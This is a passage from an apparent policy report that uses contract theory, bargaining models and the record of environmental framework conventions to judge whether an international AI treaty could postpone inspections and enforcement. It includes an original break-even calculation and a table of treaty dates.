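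Governments negotiating AI inspections could have similar worries. A government that asked for a long notice period might lead its rival to suspect a hidden project, and one that pressed for detailed rules on models escaping human control might seem to have had such an accident. A pre-drafted agreement could ease this problem, since no government would have to propose a term that outside experts had already included. A government might still reveal something by asking to delete the term.

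### Paying at the start or in the dispute

Scott and Triantis distinguish the front-end costs of negotiating and drafting a contract from the back-end costs of enforcing it. A vague term has lower front-end costs than a precise one but higher back-end costs. In a database of 24,965 contracts, 17% contained the phrase "best efforts", and more than half contained the word "reasonable". Businesses evidently find vague terms useful, although some economists had predicted that businesses would avoid them.

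One of Scott and Triantis's examples is a lawsuit between brewers. Falstaff bought Ballantine's distribution network, partly in exchange for a royalty of 50 cents on each barrel of beer sold over six years. Since the royalty reduced Falstaff's profit on every barrel, the contract also required Falstaff to use its best efforts to keep sales high. The parties never defined "best efforts." When the seller sued, the judge chose to measure Falstaff's efforts against the sales of two similar brewers that made and distributed their own beer.

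Leaving this choice to the judge spared the parties the cost of agreeing on benchmarks for every possible market, and it let the judge look back at what had actually happened. Parties who use vague terms also pay to resolve only the disputes that arise, and they often settle those without a trial. But parties usually know more about their business than they can convey to a court. Scott and Triantis therefore expect precise terms where the right measure is unlikely to change with circumstances, and vague terms where it probably will.

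By that reasoning, an AI treaty could state exactly how soon inspectors may enter a data centre, because the deadline shouldn't depend much on how developers train their models. It could be less exact about which records inspectors may see, since the useful records will change as training methods do. "All records reasonably needed to establish compliance" might stay useful longer than a list, if someone other than the inspected government could decide what was reasonable.

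### Is unpredictability a good excuse?

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that the inability to foresee everything, a common defense of incomplete agreements, is not enough to explain their gaps in the models economists normally use. Those models assume that the parties can estimate how much they might gain or lose, even if they can't describe the events that would cause it. The parties can therefore write a contract about gains and losses now and fill in the physical details once they know them.

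Tirole illustrates the idea with a company that hires a laboratory to invent something neither of them can yet describe. Under their contract, the laboratory will later describe a technique, and the company must then either accept it at a fixed price or refuse it and pay nothing. They also agree not to renegotiate. Suppose a successful invention would be worth $100 million to the company and the price is $70 million. The company will accept a useful invention and refuse a worthless one, so the contract works as well as one that described the invention from the start. If they could renegotiate, though, the company could refuse a useful invention and push the price down to $50 million.

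Maskin and Tirole's general result relies on a more complicated procedure, in which the parties report what has happened and can challenge each other's reports. The payoffs make honesty the best strategy. Maskin and Tirole don't claim that real parties use such procedures or should. They accept that the costs of foreseeing and describing events matter in practice, and conclude that economists need a better theory of people with limited powers of reasoning.

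In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and Moore replied with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. They showed that if the setting is complex enough and the parties can't rule out renegotiation, even the best contract may achieve no more than having none. Maskin and Tirole's proof had also used a well-known procedure for getting truthful reports. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* shows that this procedure can stop producing them if there is even slight uncertainty about what each party knows.

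These replies weaken the objection considerably, but it still counts somewhat against the common argument that a treaty should omit inspections altogether because nobody knows how developers will train AI models in five years. A treaty could set out who may demand an inspection, who decides and what happens after a refusal, and leave the technical methods until later. It would be risky, however, to rely on governments to report honestly on themselves and each other, because rivals with secret AI programmes have far more than slight doubts about what the other side knows.

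### Treaties without courts

Much of this theory assumes that a court can interpret or enforce the contract. A judge could decide what "best efforts" meant for Falstaff, and Tirole's research contract is lodged with a court or an arbitrator who can hold the parties to it. Most treaties have no equivalent. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police force to enforce its judgments.

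Parties can still cooperate. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* points out that legal enforcement is only one way to secure cooperation, and that it plays a limited role in many relationships. The builder in the earlier example did careful work on the kitchen to win the next job, and no court was involved. Governments also have future dealings to protect, and one that cheats on a trade agreement can expect its partners to retaliate.

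The prospect of retaliation is less reassuring for frontier AI. It works best when the injured side can respond before a breach does too much damage. A homeowner with a bad kitchen can still choose another builder for the bathroom, but a government that discovered a secret AI project might be too late to prevent a catastrophe or catch up with a rival.

The lack of a court also makes vague terms more dangerous. If a treaty promised inspectors "adequate access" to AI developers and set up no tribunal, each government could decide for itself what was adequate. A council wouldn't solve the problem if the accused government could veto its decisions, as the United States and China could under the MIRI draft. Governments would get the benefits that businesses get from vague terms only if some body could interpret the treaty over the objections of the state under inspection. They could leave many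 details of inspection to that body, but the original treaty would have to create it and set its voting rules.

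## Does postponing enforcement make a bargain easier to reach and to finish?

Governments have to agree on a treaty's terms before they can enforce them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled both steps together and found that when governments care more about the future, a treaty is easier to enforce but can be harder to agree on. They have less reason to cheat, because they could lose years of future cooperation by cheating. But they also gain more from favourable terms, so they hold out longer to get them.

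### Holding out for better terms

In the model, two countries choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but they disagree about which is better. Until one gives in, both go without the benefits of cooperation. Once they have a deal, each can keep to it or cheat. If one catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good.

In simplified notation, a country will keep to the deal if

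r × L ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where r is the annual rate at which it discounts the future, L is the time before the other country notices cheating and responds, a is what cheating pays per year in the meantime, c is the yearly cost of having no cooperation, and z is the yearly benefit of the deal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the discount rate is 10%, the deal is worth 0.5 a year and a collapse would mean a loss of 1 a year. If a cheater gains 3 a year, the deal holds as long as the other side would respond within about 4.7 years. If the cheater gains 20, the response has to come within nine months. A secret lead in AI could be extremely valuable, so a limit on AI would probably need much faster detection than most treaties do.

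If both deals would hold, the countries have something to fight over. When they don't settle at once, the average delay is

T = D / (r × B)

where D is how much more a country gets per year from its preferred deal than from the other one. B adds up what each country would gain per year from its less preferred deal, compared with no deal. In one of Fearon's examples, D is 1, B is 10 and the discount rate is 10%, so the average delay is one year. If the countries discounted the future at only 2% a year, it would be five years.

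The early nuclear arms race fits this pattern. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". A government that thinks it is winning the AI race could reason the same way.

The result depends on there being only two possible deals. If countries can propose any compromise and know how much the other side needs an agreement, standard bargaining models predict that they will settle immediately. If they don't know how much the other side needs one, delay can return, because a country can hold out to show that it can manage without a deal.

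### Bargaining over something nobody can enforce

If the countries expect that neither deal would hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously. They might as well hold out forever, or sign anything and ignore it. Fearon expects governments in this situation to discuss how to make monitoring possible, not to talk at all, or to sign vague agreements for political purposes, including "framework agreements" that organise later discussions.

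In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was more interested in winning over public opinion than in reaching an agreement. The American and Soviet governments then spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, mainly disputing how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them. In 1963 they settled for a narrower ban that left out underground tests but covered tests in the atmosphere, which each side could easily detect.

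Satellites later made it possible to count missiles, and the hardest questions in the talks that produced the 1972 arms agreements were which missiles to count and how many each side could have. In both cases, the negotiators limited their promises to what they could already check, rather than promising more and postponing verification. An AI treaty could do the same by starting with what governments can observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres.

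These cases may make enforcement look like a smaller obstacle than it is, because researchers usually study negotiations that took place, and governments may never start talks if they think enforcement is hopeless. Enforcement is the main obstacle in some areas. Drezner (2000), for example, concluded that enforcement difficulties, rather than bargaining problems, undermine joint economic sanctions.

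### When postponement shortens the talks

Fearon did not model postponed enforcement, but the formula for delay suggests that leaving out inspections saves time if it reduces the disagreement, D, by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of having a deal, B.

Suppose talks that include inspections would take a year on average, as in the example above. If leaving out inspections halves the disagreement and doesn't affect the benefit, the average falls to six months. If it halves both, the average is still a year, because the countries have less to fight over but also less reason to hurry. If it halves the disagreement and removes 80% of the benefit, the average rises to two and a half years.

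Inspections are probably one of the largest sources of disagreement between the United States and China over a limit on AI training, but they would also provide much of the limit's benefit. Leaving them out could therefore save little or no time. Leaving them out of an agreement to report accidents would probably save more, because reporting is useful even without inspectors.

Postponing enforcement tends to save the most time when enforcement is least likely to follow. If governments are confident that it will follow, they expect the limits to bind them eventually, so they have almost as much reason to fight over those limits now as they would if the agreement already included enforcement. If they doubt it, they may sign sooner, but they also have less reason to trust each other's promises.

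Postponing enforcement can also reopen the original argument. A government that accepted a tight training limit when nobody could check compliance might later refuse inspections until the others relaxed the limit. The second negotiation would then cover both the limit and inspections. It could still be easier than the first if verification had improved in the meantime, as it did when satellites became available.

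Making an agreement temporary also lowers the stakes. The sooner a deal expires, the less a country gains by holding out for better terms. Fearon contrasts central banks, which quickly agree to support a currency together, with governments in border disputes, which can argue for decades because they expect a settlement to last. For the same reason, governments might conclude a two-year AI agreement faster than a permanent one. But short agreements affect how governments prepare for the next negotiation.

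### Investing before the next negotiation

Suppose a supplier could spend $60,000 on a machine that makes parts for only one customer. The parts would be worth $100,000 to the customer, but the two haven't agreed on a price. Once the supplier has bought the machine, it can't get the money back, and an even split of the $100,000 would give it only $50,000. A supplier that foresees this won't buy the machine, and the two lose a project that would have made them $40,000 together.

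Economists call this hold-up. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart analysed how it depends on who owns the assets, since the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and Moore showed in 1988 that parties may invest too little when they can't commit not to renegotiate a contract.

*Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) applies the idea to treaties that limit emissions but don't say how much each country must invest in clean technology. A country with plenty of wind power can cut its emissions cheaply, so in the next negotiation the others will expect it to cut more. Countries therefore invest too little when a treaty is short or about to expire. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of such models, shows that if ten identical countries negotiate, each gets only a tenth of the value its technology still has when the next round begins.

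A short-term climate agreement can leave everyone worse off than no agreement. Countries expect the negotiations to reduce total emissions, so each sees less need to invest in clean energy. Everyone is more likely to end up worse off when there are many countries, investment is expensive and the technology lasts a long time.

In these models, renegotiation discourages investment when countries let the old commitments expire. If the old commitments stay in force until countries agree on new ones, renegotiation can produce the best possible result. Countries first set very strict limits, then invest because they might have to meet them, and finally agree to relax them. A country that hasn't invested would suffer most under the strict limits, so it is in a weak position to demand concessions.

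Governments preparing for AI inspections could face a similar problem. If one government had already moved its AI chips to sites that inspectors could monitor, inspections would place little extra burden on it, and its rival might demand other concessions in return for accepting them. A government that expected this might delay moving its chips. To discourage this, a treaty could keep a very low limit on training until the parties agreed on inspections. However, Harstad assumes in this part of the survey that countries obey the standing limits. A low training limit would put little pressure on a government that could secretly exceed it, so even this solution needs some verification from the start.

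Lengthening the agreement would reduce hold-up, but it would also commit governments to rules that may become outdated. In Harstad's models, the best length is shorter when the future is more uncertain. A long commitment to one set of AI inspection methods is therefore unattractive, though governments could still make the basic right to inspect permanent.

### When hold-up brings countries in

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that leaving investment out of a climate treaty can help a large coalition of countries form.

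Suppose most countries join, but one stays out to benefit from the others' efforts. The members expect it to come back at the next negotiation, so they sign a short agreement instead of locking in the smaller group. Because another round is coming soon, they invest less (the hold-up problem), and the absent country suffers from the additional pollution. If it foresees this, it joins at the beginning, and the members sign a long agreement that avoids the hold-up problem.

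If the treaty also fixed investment, countries would have no hold-up to fear, and most would stay out. In the simplest models, no more than three join. If the treaty leaves investment out, Harstad's formulas show that, with a discount factor of 0.9, up to 21 countries can stay together when investing in clean energy costs about as much as using less energy. The maximum falls to six when investing costs 1.5 times as much as using less energy, and to three when it costs five times as much.

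The table shows which assumptions lead to the different lessons.

| Assumption or result | *Climate Contracts* | *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A fixed group takes part | Each country decides whether to join |
| Length of the agreement | Short terms bring new negotiations sooner | Members choose the length after seeing who joined |
| Effect of hold-up | Countries invest too little | The threat of low investment discourages countries from staying out |
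| What the treaty leaves open | Investment | Investment |
| Limits on emissions | Countries obey them | Countries obey them |

The last two rows matter most for postponed enforcement. Both models leave investment open but assume that countries obey the emissions limits, so neither shows that a treaty can work while its main obligation is unenforceable.

The more encouraging result also depends on hold-up causing large losses. Eichner added a second clean technology that countries can build quickly. If that technology is cheap enough, hold-up stops mattering and a large group is no longer feasible. For AI, the threat of a short agreement could persuade a government to join only if that government would lose a lot from its rivals' poor preparation.

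### Few members or many

Governments can also try to simplify a negotiation by inviting fewer countries. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) explains why states might admit members in order of how much each wants to cooperate. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) illustrates this reasoning with eleven countries ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven vote on a single limit, the result is the limit the sixth country prefers, whereas a vote among only the first five produces the stricter limit preferred by the third.

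The same reasoning applies to a later vote on enforcement. If all eleven countries sign a treaty and then vote on how intrusive inspections should be, they will choose the level the sixth country wants. If the first five agree on inspections before admitting anyone else, the others have to accept stricter rules or stay out. Starting with many members and postponing enforcement therefore gives reluctant governments more influence over enforcement.

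Gilligan argues that the trade-off between many members and strict obligations disappears if members can have different limits. In one example, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. Including the fifth reduces it to about 2.2. The fifth country cuts its emissions by only a third, but this leads most of the others to cut more than they would in a treaty without it.

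But the fifth country would be better off staying out while the others made their cuts. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect unless every invited country accepts. Real treaties rarely require that, although an AI treaty could require American and Chinese ratification before taking effect.

Later research suggests that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on the kind of agreement. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that it affects the first trade agreement among a group of states but not the follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the usual account of the trade-off too simple, because agreements can be deep in some ways and shallow in others.

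Weak commitments can also be worthwhile if they attract enough members. In a simple model in Harstad's survey, at most three countries join when each has to give the other members' interests the same weight as its own. When each gives them half that weight, five can join. Each member still contributes as much as before, because the larger membership makes up for the weaker commitment, so the total rises by two-thirds. This is a good argument for modest climate treaties, because nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, but it is less persuasive for frontier AI, where few countries have leading developers.

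A group of governments without the United States and China could agree on strict inspections but have little to inspect. A limit on training compute probably also has to be the same everywhere, because a dangerous model is dangerous wherever someone trains it. The assumption that Gilligan criticises therefore fits this limit fairly well. It makes sense for the United States and China to settle the inspections for such a limit first and admit other countries afterwards. There is less reason to keep the initial group small for duties that can vary more between countries, such as reporting on small computing clusters.

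### A break-even calculation

None of these papers directly compares a complete treaty with one that adds enforcement later. The simple model below does. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented to show what the choice depends on.

Suppose an agreement with full enforcement is worth 10 a year, and one without enforcement is worth 4. The discount factor is 0.9, so a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit this year. Governments need three years to agree on a complete text but one year to agree on a partial text without enforcement. Once they have the partial agreement, they have a probability q each year of agreeing on enforcement, which takes effect the following year.

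Permanent full enforcement is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 when it begins. The complete text takes effect after three years, so its value today is 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9.

Let V be the value of the partial text at the moment it begins. It provides 4 in its first year. The next year, the parties either have full enforcement, worth 100, or are back where they started, with V. So

V = 4 + 0.9 × [100q + (1 − q)V]

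which gives

V = (4 + 90q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

The partial text begins after one year, so today it is worth 0.9V. It beats the complete text if 0.9V is greater than 72.9, or V is greater than 81. That requires

4 + 90q > 81 × (0.1 + 0.9q)

17.1q > 4.1

so q must exceed about 24%. At that rate, governments would wait a little over four years on average for enforcement. It would start about two years later than under the complete text, and the benefits of the early, unenforced agreement would just make up for the delay.

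If the complete text would take eight years, it is worth only about 43 today. V then has to exceed 47.8, and a q of about 2% is enough. This is weaker support for postponement than it sounds, because at the break-even point the average wait for enforcement is about 60 years. The partial text is better mainly because an unenforced agreement that begins seven years earlier is worth almost as much as an enforced one that begins later. If the unenforced agreement were worth 4.8 a year instead of 4, the partial text would be better even if enforcement never arrived.

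If the complete text takes three years but the unenforced agreement is worth only 1 a year, the condition becomes 17.1q > 7.1, and q must exceed about 42%. A training limit that nobody can verify is probably closer to this case. An unenforced incident-reporting duty could plausibly be worth 4 or more a year.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, governments are certain to agree on the complete text if they keep talking. This assumption favors the complete text. If the talks had a 20% chance of ending with no agreement, the partial text would need a q of only about 8%.

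The model also favors the partial text because in it an unenforced agreement always does some good. A real one could do harm by creating false reassurance. One government might slow its own AI work believing that its rival had done the same, or the public might stop demanding safeguards because a treaty seemed to provide them. If this harm made the unenforced agreement worth −2 a year, q would have to exceed about 59%.

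AI progress during the delay could make inspections less useful, as Scher and colleagues warn, but that would also reduce the value of a complete text that took three years to negotiate. If each year of delay reduced the total value of enforcement by a tenth, the break-even q would rise only from 24% to about 26%.

Whether governments can keep trying matters much more. The model assumes they can try every year forever, with the same chance of success, q, each time. In reality, q would probably fall once the crisis had passed, and a government that benefited from the lack of inspections could stall.

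Suppose governments had only four annual chances to add enforcement and, if they failed, the unenforced agreement continued at 4 a year. They would need about a 36% chance of success each year for the partial text to be the better choice. With two chances they would need about 54% each time, and with one about 76%.

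## How often have framework conventions led to enforceable rules?

Framework conventions have rarely led to enforceable rules, and the few that did took years. Five of the best known, on ozone, climate, biodiversity, tobacco and long-range air pollution, have produced fifteen later agreements. Only two of these, the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on climate, let governments penalize another state or restrict trade with it, and Kyoto's penalties never became legally binding. The median time from a convention's adoption to its first protocol's entry into force was eleven years.

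### How the form works

A framework convention splits treaty-making into two steps. According to Villalobos and Maas in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the first treaty normally contains objectives, broad duties, and institutions to keep the process going. The 1985 ozone convention is typical. Its articles, listed in UNEP's *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, include general obligations, research, a conference of the parties, a secretariat, and a procedure for adopting protocols.

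The conference of the parties is a regular meeting where all the member governments review how the convention is working and negotiate protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty with its own ratification, so a party to the convention can stay out of it. Usually, only parties to the convention may join a protocol.

The broad duties bind states as soon as the convention takes effect. Villalobos and Maas point out that these duties set only a minimum, so ambitious governments can do more, but reluctant ones treat the minimum as all they have to do.

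Matz-Lück (2009) argues in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* that protocols are "not per se easier to negotiate or more flexible", because they follow the same law of treaties as any other agreement. This is a reason to doubt the UN guide's view that a framework makes protocols quicker to conclude.

### Fifteen later agreements

The table gives official dates. Those for the Kyoto and Montreal protocols, the biodiversity convention and the tobacco protocol come from the United Nations treaty database. The fourth column shows the number of years from the parent convention's adoption to the later agreement's entry into force.

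| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Years from convention | Checks or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone convention | Mar 1985 | Sep 1988 | | National reports |
| Montreal Protocol | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 3.8 | Limits on trade with non-parties, later a compliance procedure |
| Climate convention | May 1992 | Mar 1994 | | National reports |
| Kyoto Protocol | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | 12.8 | Expert review, penalties without legal force |
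| Paris Agreement | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 24.5 | Expert review, no penalties |
| Biodiversity convention | May 1992 | Dec 1993 | | National reports |
| Cartagena Protocol (modified organisms) | Jan 2000 | Sep 2003 | 11.3 | Supportive compliance committee |
| Nagoya Protocol (genetic resources) | Oct 2010 | Oct 2014 | 22.4 | National checkpoints, supportive committee |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Protocol (liability) | Oct 2010 | Mar 2018 | 25.8 | No penalties for states |
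| Tobacco convention | May 2003 | Feb 2005 | | National reports |
| Illicit tobacco trade protocol | Nov 2012 | Sep 2018 | 15.3 | Tracking of tobacco products, no penalties for states |
| Air pollution convention | Nov 1979 | Mar 1983 | | Exchange of data |
| Monitoring protocol (EMEP) | Sep 1984 | Jan 1988 | 8.2 | Funding for shared monitoring |
| First sulphur protocol | Jul 1985 | Sep 1987 | 7.8 | National reports |
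| Nitrogen oxides protocol | Oct 1988 | Feb 1991 | 11.3 | National reports |
| Volatile organic compounds protocol | Nov 1991 | Sep 1997 | 17.9 | National reports |
| Second sulphur protocol | Jun 1994 | Aug 1998 | 18.7 | Implementation committee, no penalties |
| Persistent organic pollutants protocol | Jun 1998 | Oct 2003 | 23.9 | Same committee |
| Heavy metals protocol | Jun 1998 | Dec 2003 | 24.1 | Same committee |
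| Gothenburg Protocol (several pollutants) | Nov 1999 | May 2005 | 25.5 | Same committee |

The framework conventions took effect fairly quickly, within about three and a half years. The agreements that followed usually added new targets or procedures rather than enforcement. Where environmental agreements have a follow-up mechanism at all, it is meant to help states and excludes sanctions, according to the Stimson Center's *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* (2025). Newer conventions, including the Council of Europe's on AI and the WHO Pandemic Agreement, also begin as frameworks.

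The air pollution treaties have some of the best verification in the group, and governments set it up early. They adopted the EMEP protocol nine months before their first limit on emissions. Under the protocol, the parties pay for a central analysis of air measurements, an evaluation of emissions data and models of how much pollution crosses each border, according to *The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, a summary by the German environment ministry (BMU). It helped that a station in one country can measure pollution from another, so no government had to admit foreign inspectors. AI agreements would have less of this advantage because a training run leaves far less evidence abroad.

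A convention can be ratified quickly and still take years to produce a protocol. The tobacco convention is one of the UN's most rapidly ratified treaties, according to the preamble in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's text of the tobacco protocol (2018), but its only protocol took effect fifteen years after governments adopted the convention. Governments then had another five years to set up a global system for tracking tobacco products, as ECL (2018), an association of European cancer leagues, explained. The system, due by 2023, checks the supply chain rather than the governments.

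These dates allow a rough estimate of q, the yearly chance of adding enforcement in the break-even calculation above. The gaps between each convention taking effect and its first protocol total 39 years across the five, which gives a rate of about 13% a year. Penalties or trade restrictions were added twice in about 110 combined years, or 2% a year. Postponing enforcement breaks even at 24% a year if a complete treaty would take three years, and at 2% if it would take eight. On this record, postponement makes sense mainly when the alternative is a very long negotiation, or when the unenforced agreement is valuable by itself. Five famous treaties can't give a reliable rate, though, and most of them contained no promise of penalties.

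Updating the rules is slow too. Governments agreed on changes to the Gothenburg Protocol in 2012, and the changes took effect in October 2019, according to IISD's *Air Pollution Protocol Regulating Fine Particulate Matter Enters into Force* (2019). Amendments on heavy metals, also agreed in 2012, took effect in February 2022. If updating a limit on AI training compute took that long, the limit would be obsolete long before the update took effect.

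States can act before a treaty binds them, so the dates overstate some of the delay. According to EU Monitor, when governments signed the air pollution convention in 1979, they also resolved to carry it out as far as possible before it entered into force.

### Climate: penalties that came and went

The 1992 climate convention asked industrial countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. It required them to report on their progress but had no penalty for missing the aim. By 1995 the parties had agreed that these duties were inadequate and began negotiating what became the Kyoto Protocol. According to the climate secretariat's page on the *Kyoto Protocol*, the protocol commits industrial countries to stabilise their emissions, which the convention had only encouraged them to do.

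The Kyoto Protocol set national limits for 2008 to 2012 but left the consequences of exceeding them for later. Article 18 required the parties to approve a compliance procedure at their first meeting, including an indicative list of consequences, but any procedure with binding consequences would need an amendment to the protocol. Three-quarters of the parties would have to accept such an amendment, and it would bind only those that did, so a government that expected to exceed its limit could avoid binding consequences by not accepting it.

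The protocol also took more than seven years to enter into force. It needed 55 ratifications, including from industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States signed in 1998 but never ratified, which made Russia's decision critical. The protocol took effect in February 2005, ninety days after Russia ratified.

By then governments had designed a fairly serious compliance system. They adopted the detailed rules in Marrakesh in 2001 and approved the compliance procedure at the first meeting of the parties in 2005, by an ordinary decision rather than an amendment. Expert teams reviewed each country's emissions data, and a committee with an enforcement branch could suspend a country from emissions trading. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, so a country that emitted 10 million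 tonnes too much would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance.

The system worked when the failure was in reporting. In 2008 the enforcement branch suspended Greece from emissions trading because of problems with its emissions data. Greece fixed the problems and regained its trading rights within months.

It was much weaker against a country that missed its main target. Canada was on course to exceed its limit by a wide margin, and Prime Minister Stephen Harper withdrew the country from the protocol in 2011, as Arctic Portal's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* notes. Canada left before anyone could apply the penalty. The 30% rule also had no effect on countries without a limit in the next period, and Japan and Russia declined to take one. The amendment with the new limits entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period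 it covered.

Governments abandoned penalties in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each country chooses its own target and must submit and report on it, but has no legal duty to achieve it. Article 15 creates an expert committee that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case if a country fails to submit a plan or a required report, but it can't rule that a target is too weak or penalise a country for missing it.

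The Paris Agreement took effect less than eleven months after it was adopted, with the United States and China among its early members. This supports the claim that light enforcement speeds up entry into force. Light enforcement did less to keep countries in the agreement, since the United States has left twice.

The climate regime had no enforcement in 1992, moderately strong enforcement on paper by 2005, and none again after 2015. This counts against the assumption, common among advocates of deferral, that a regime gets stronger once it exists. Verification lasted better than enforcement, since expert review continued under the Paris Agreement and now covers developing countries more fully than before. This is a reason for AI negotiators to start with verification if they have time to settle only one of the two.

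### Do enforcement clauses make a difference?

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and ran a meta-analysis on the 82 stronger ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*: trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit overall.

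For those less successful subjects, Hoffman's team compared four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Only enforcement was associated with better results.

This finding counts against leaving sanctions out, but it rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the result depends on those two environmental treaties, which may have done well for other reasons. The finding is stronger because the researchers planned the comparison beforehand. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement among the features to test, although it used the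 term broadly enough to include "naming and shaming".

The result for oversight and transparency is a reason for concern about settling verification now and sanctions later. But oversight in a human rights treaty often means a committee reading governments' own reports, so the result is little evidence about the value of inspectors in a data centre.

Another finding is more favorable to early signature. Studies found larger effects when they measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations may change how governments behave. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to act, or because they want the credit. One study of the Convention Against Torture found less torture a year after signature, while another found more.

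Bernauer and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaving out enforcement clauses attracts more members to a treaty. They counted ratifications up to 2006 for 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. Other things being equal, treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications. Treaties with monitoring or enforcement clauses had about 6% more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Treaties with dispute settlement clauses had 29% more, and those with aid for developing countries had more than seven times as many.

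So precise obligations seem to have put governments off more than enforcement clauses did. For AI, this would mean that postponing enforcement would do little to attract governments if the treaty still contains an exact training limit. However, Bernauer and colleagues can't rule out that most of these enforcement clauses were nominal and gave governments nothing to fear. They also count every ratification equally, although Kyoto's 192 parties don't include the United States.

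*The Continent of International Law* (2016), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half had provisions for settling disputes. Koremenos found that states write dispute and punishment clauses more often when they have a strong incentive to cheat. Many treaties without sanctions may not need them, so their success is poor evidence that a limit on frontier AI could work without them.

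### High compliance and shallow promises

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known case against relying on sanctions in *On Compliance* (1993). They argue that states generally intend to keep their treaties, and that breaches mostly come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy. Because sanctions are costly and governments seldom use them, they recommend clarifying the rules, publishing information and helping states that fall behind. Scholars call this the managerial view.

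George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996, in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but thought this was because most treaties required little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant anyway, it will probably obey a limit of 98 with no threat of punishment. It has a much stronger reason to cheat on a limit of 60, so its compliance with the first limit doesn't show that it would obey the second.

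Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, quoted by Bernauer and colleagues, gave the Mediterranean Plan as one example and called it "an embarrassing failure". Governments had reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping and providing no way to enforce the weak ones that remained.

Kyoto fits their argument well. Igor Shishlov and others found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the first period met their limits, nine of them by using credits from abroad. But much of the fall in emissions came from the collapse of industry in former communist countries after 1990, before the protocol existed. Canada, which faced a costly target, withdrew from the protocol. The managerial view better explains Greece, which had poor data and corrected the problem, although losing its trading rights must have helped.

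The two views therefore suit different duties. A government that fails to report an AI incident may lack staff or have misunderstood the definition, and help could solve either problem, but one that secretly exceeds a training limit is probably doing so deliberately.

### Does the form cause the delay?

The dates in the table can't show that framework conventions cause delays, because governments may already have been in a stalemate when they chose a framework. Villalobos and Maas report Matz-Lück's view that the need for a framework is a sign of such a stalemate, which makes any specific protocol slow and difficult to negotiate.

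Suppose that out of 100 negotiations, 50 are easy and take 5 years to produce an enforceable rule, and 50 are hard and take 15, whatever form the treaty takes. If governments choose a framework for 40 of the hard cases and 10 of the easy ones, the frameworks will take 13 years on average and the other treaties 7. The six-year difference comes entirely from governments choosing frameworks more often for hard cases.

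Governments sorted issues this way in the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste. They put detailed rules on shipments into the convention and left liability for a later protocol. They adopted that protocol in 1999, but more than twenty years later it still lacked the 20 ratifications it needed to take effect. Governments probably left liability out because it was hard to agree on, and it would have been hard to agree on in the main treaty too.

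Frameworks could still cause some delay, because a signed convention lets governments claim progress, which may reduce the pressure to agree on enforceable rules. Villalobos and Maas cite a 2021 review by Isak Stoddard and others as suggesting that the climate convention's lack of concrete duties is one reason emissions cuts have been slow.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to start with a list of negotiations that includes those that collapsed, because a list of finished treaties omits the worst failures of the all-at-once approach. They would rate each problem's difficulty using evidence from before governments chose between a framework and a single treaty, such as the expected cost and how far apart the opening positions were. They could then compare how long frameworks and single treaties of similar difficulty took to get from the first talks to an enforceable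 rule in force. Cases where governments made the choice for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as an organisation's habit of using frameworks, would be especially useful.

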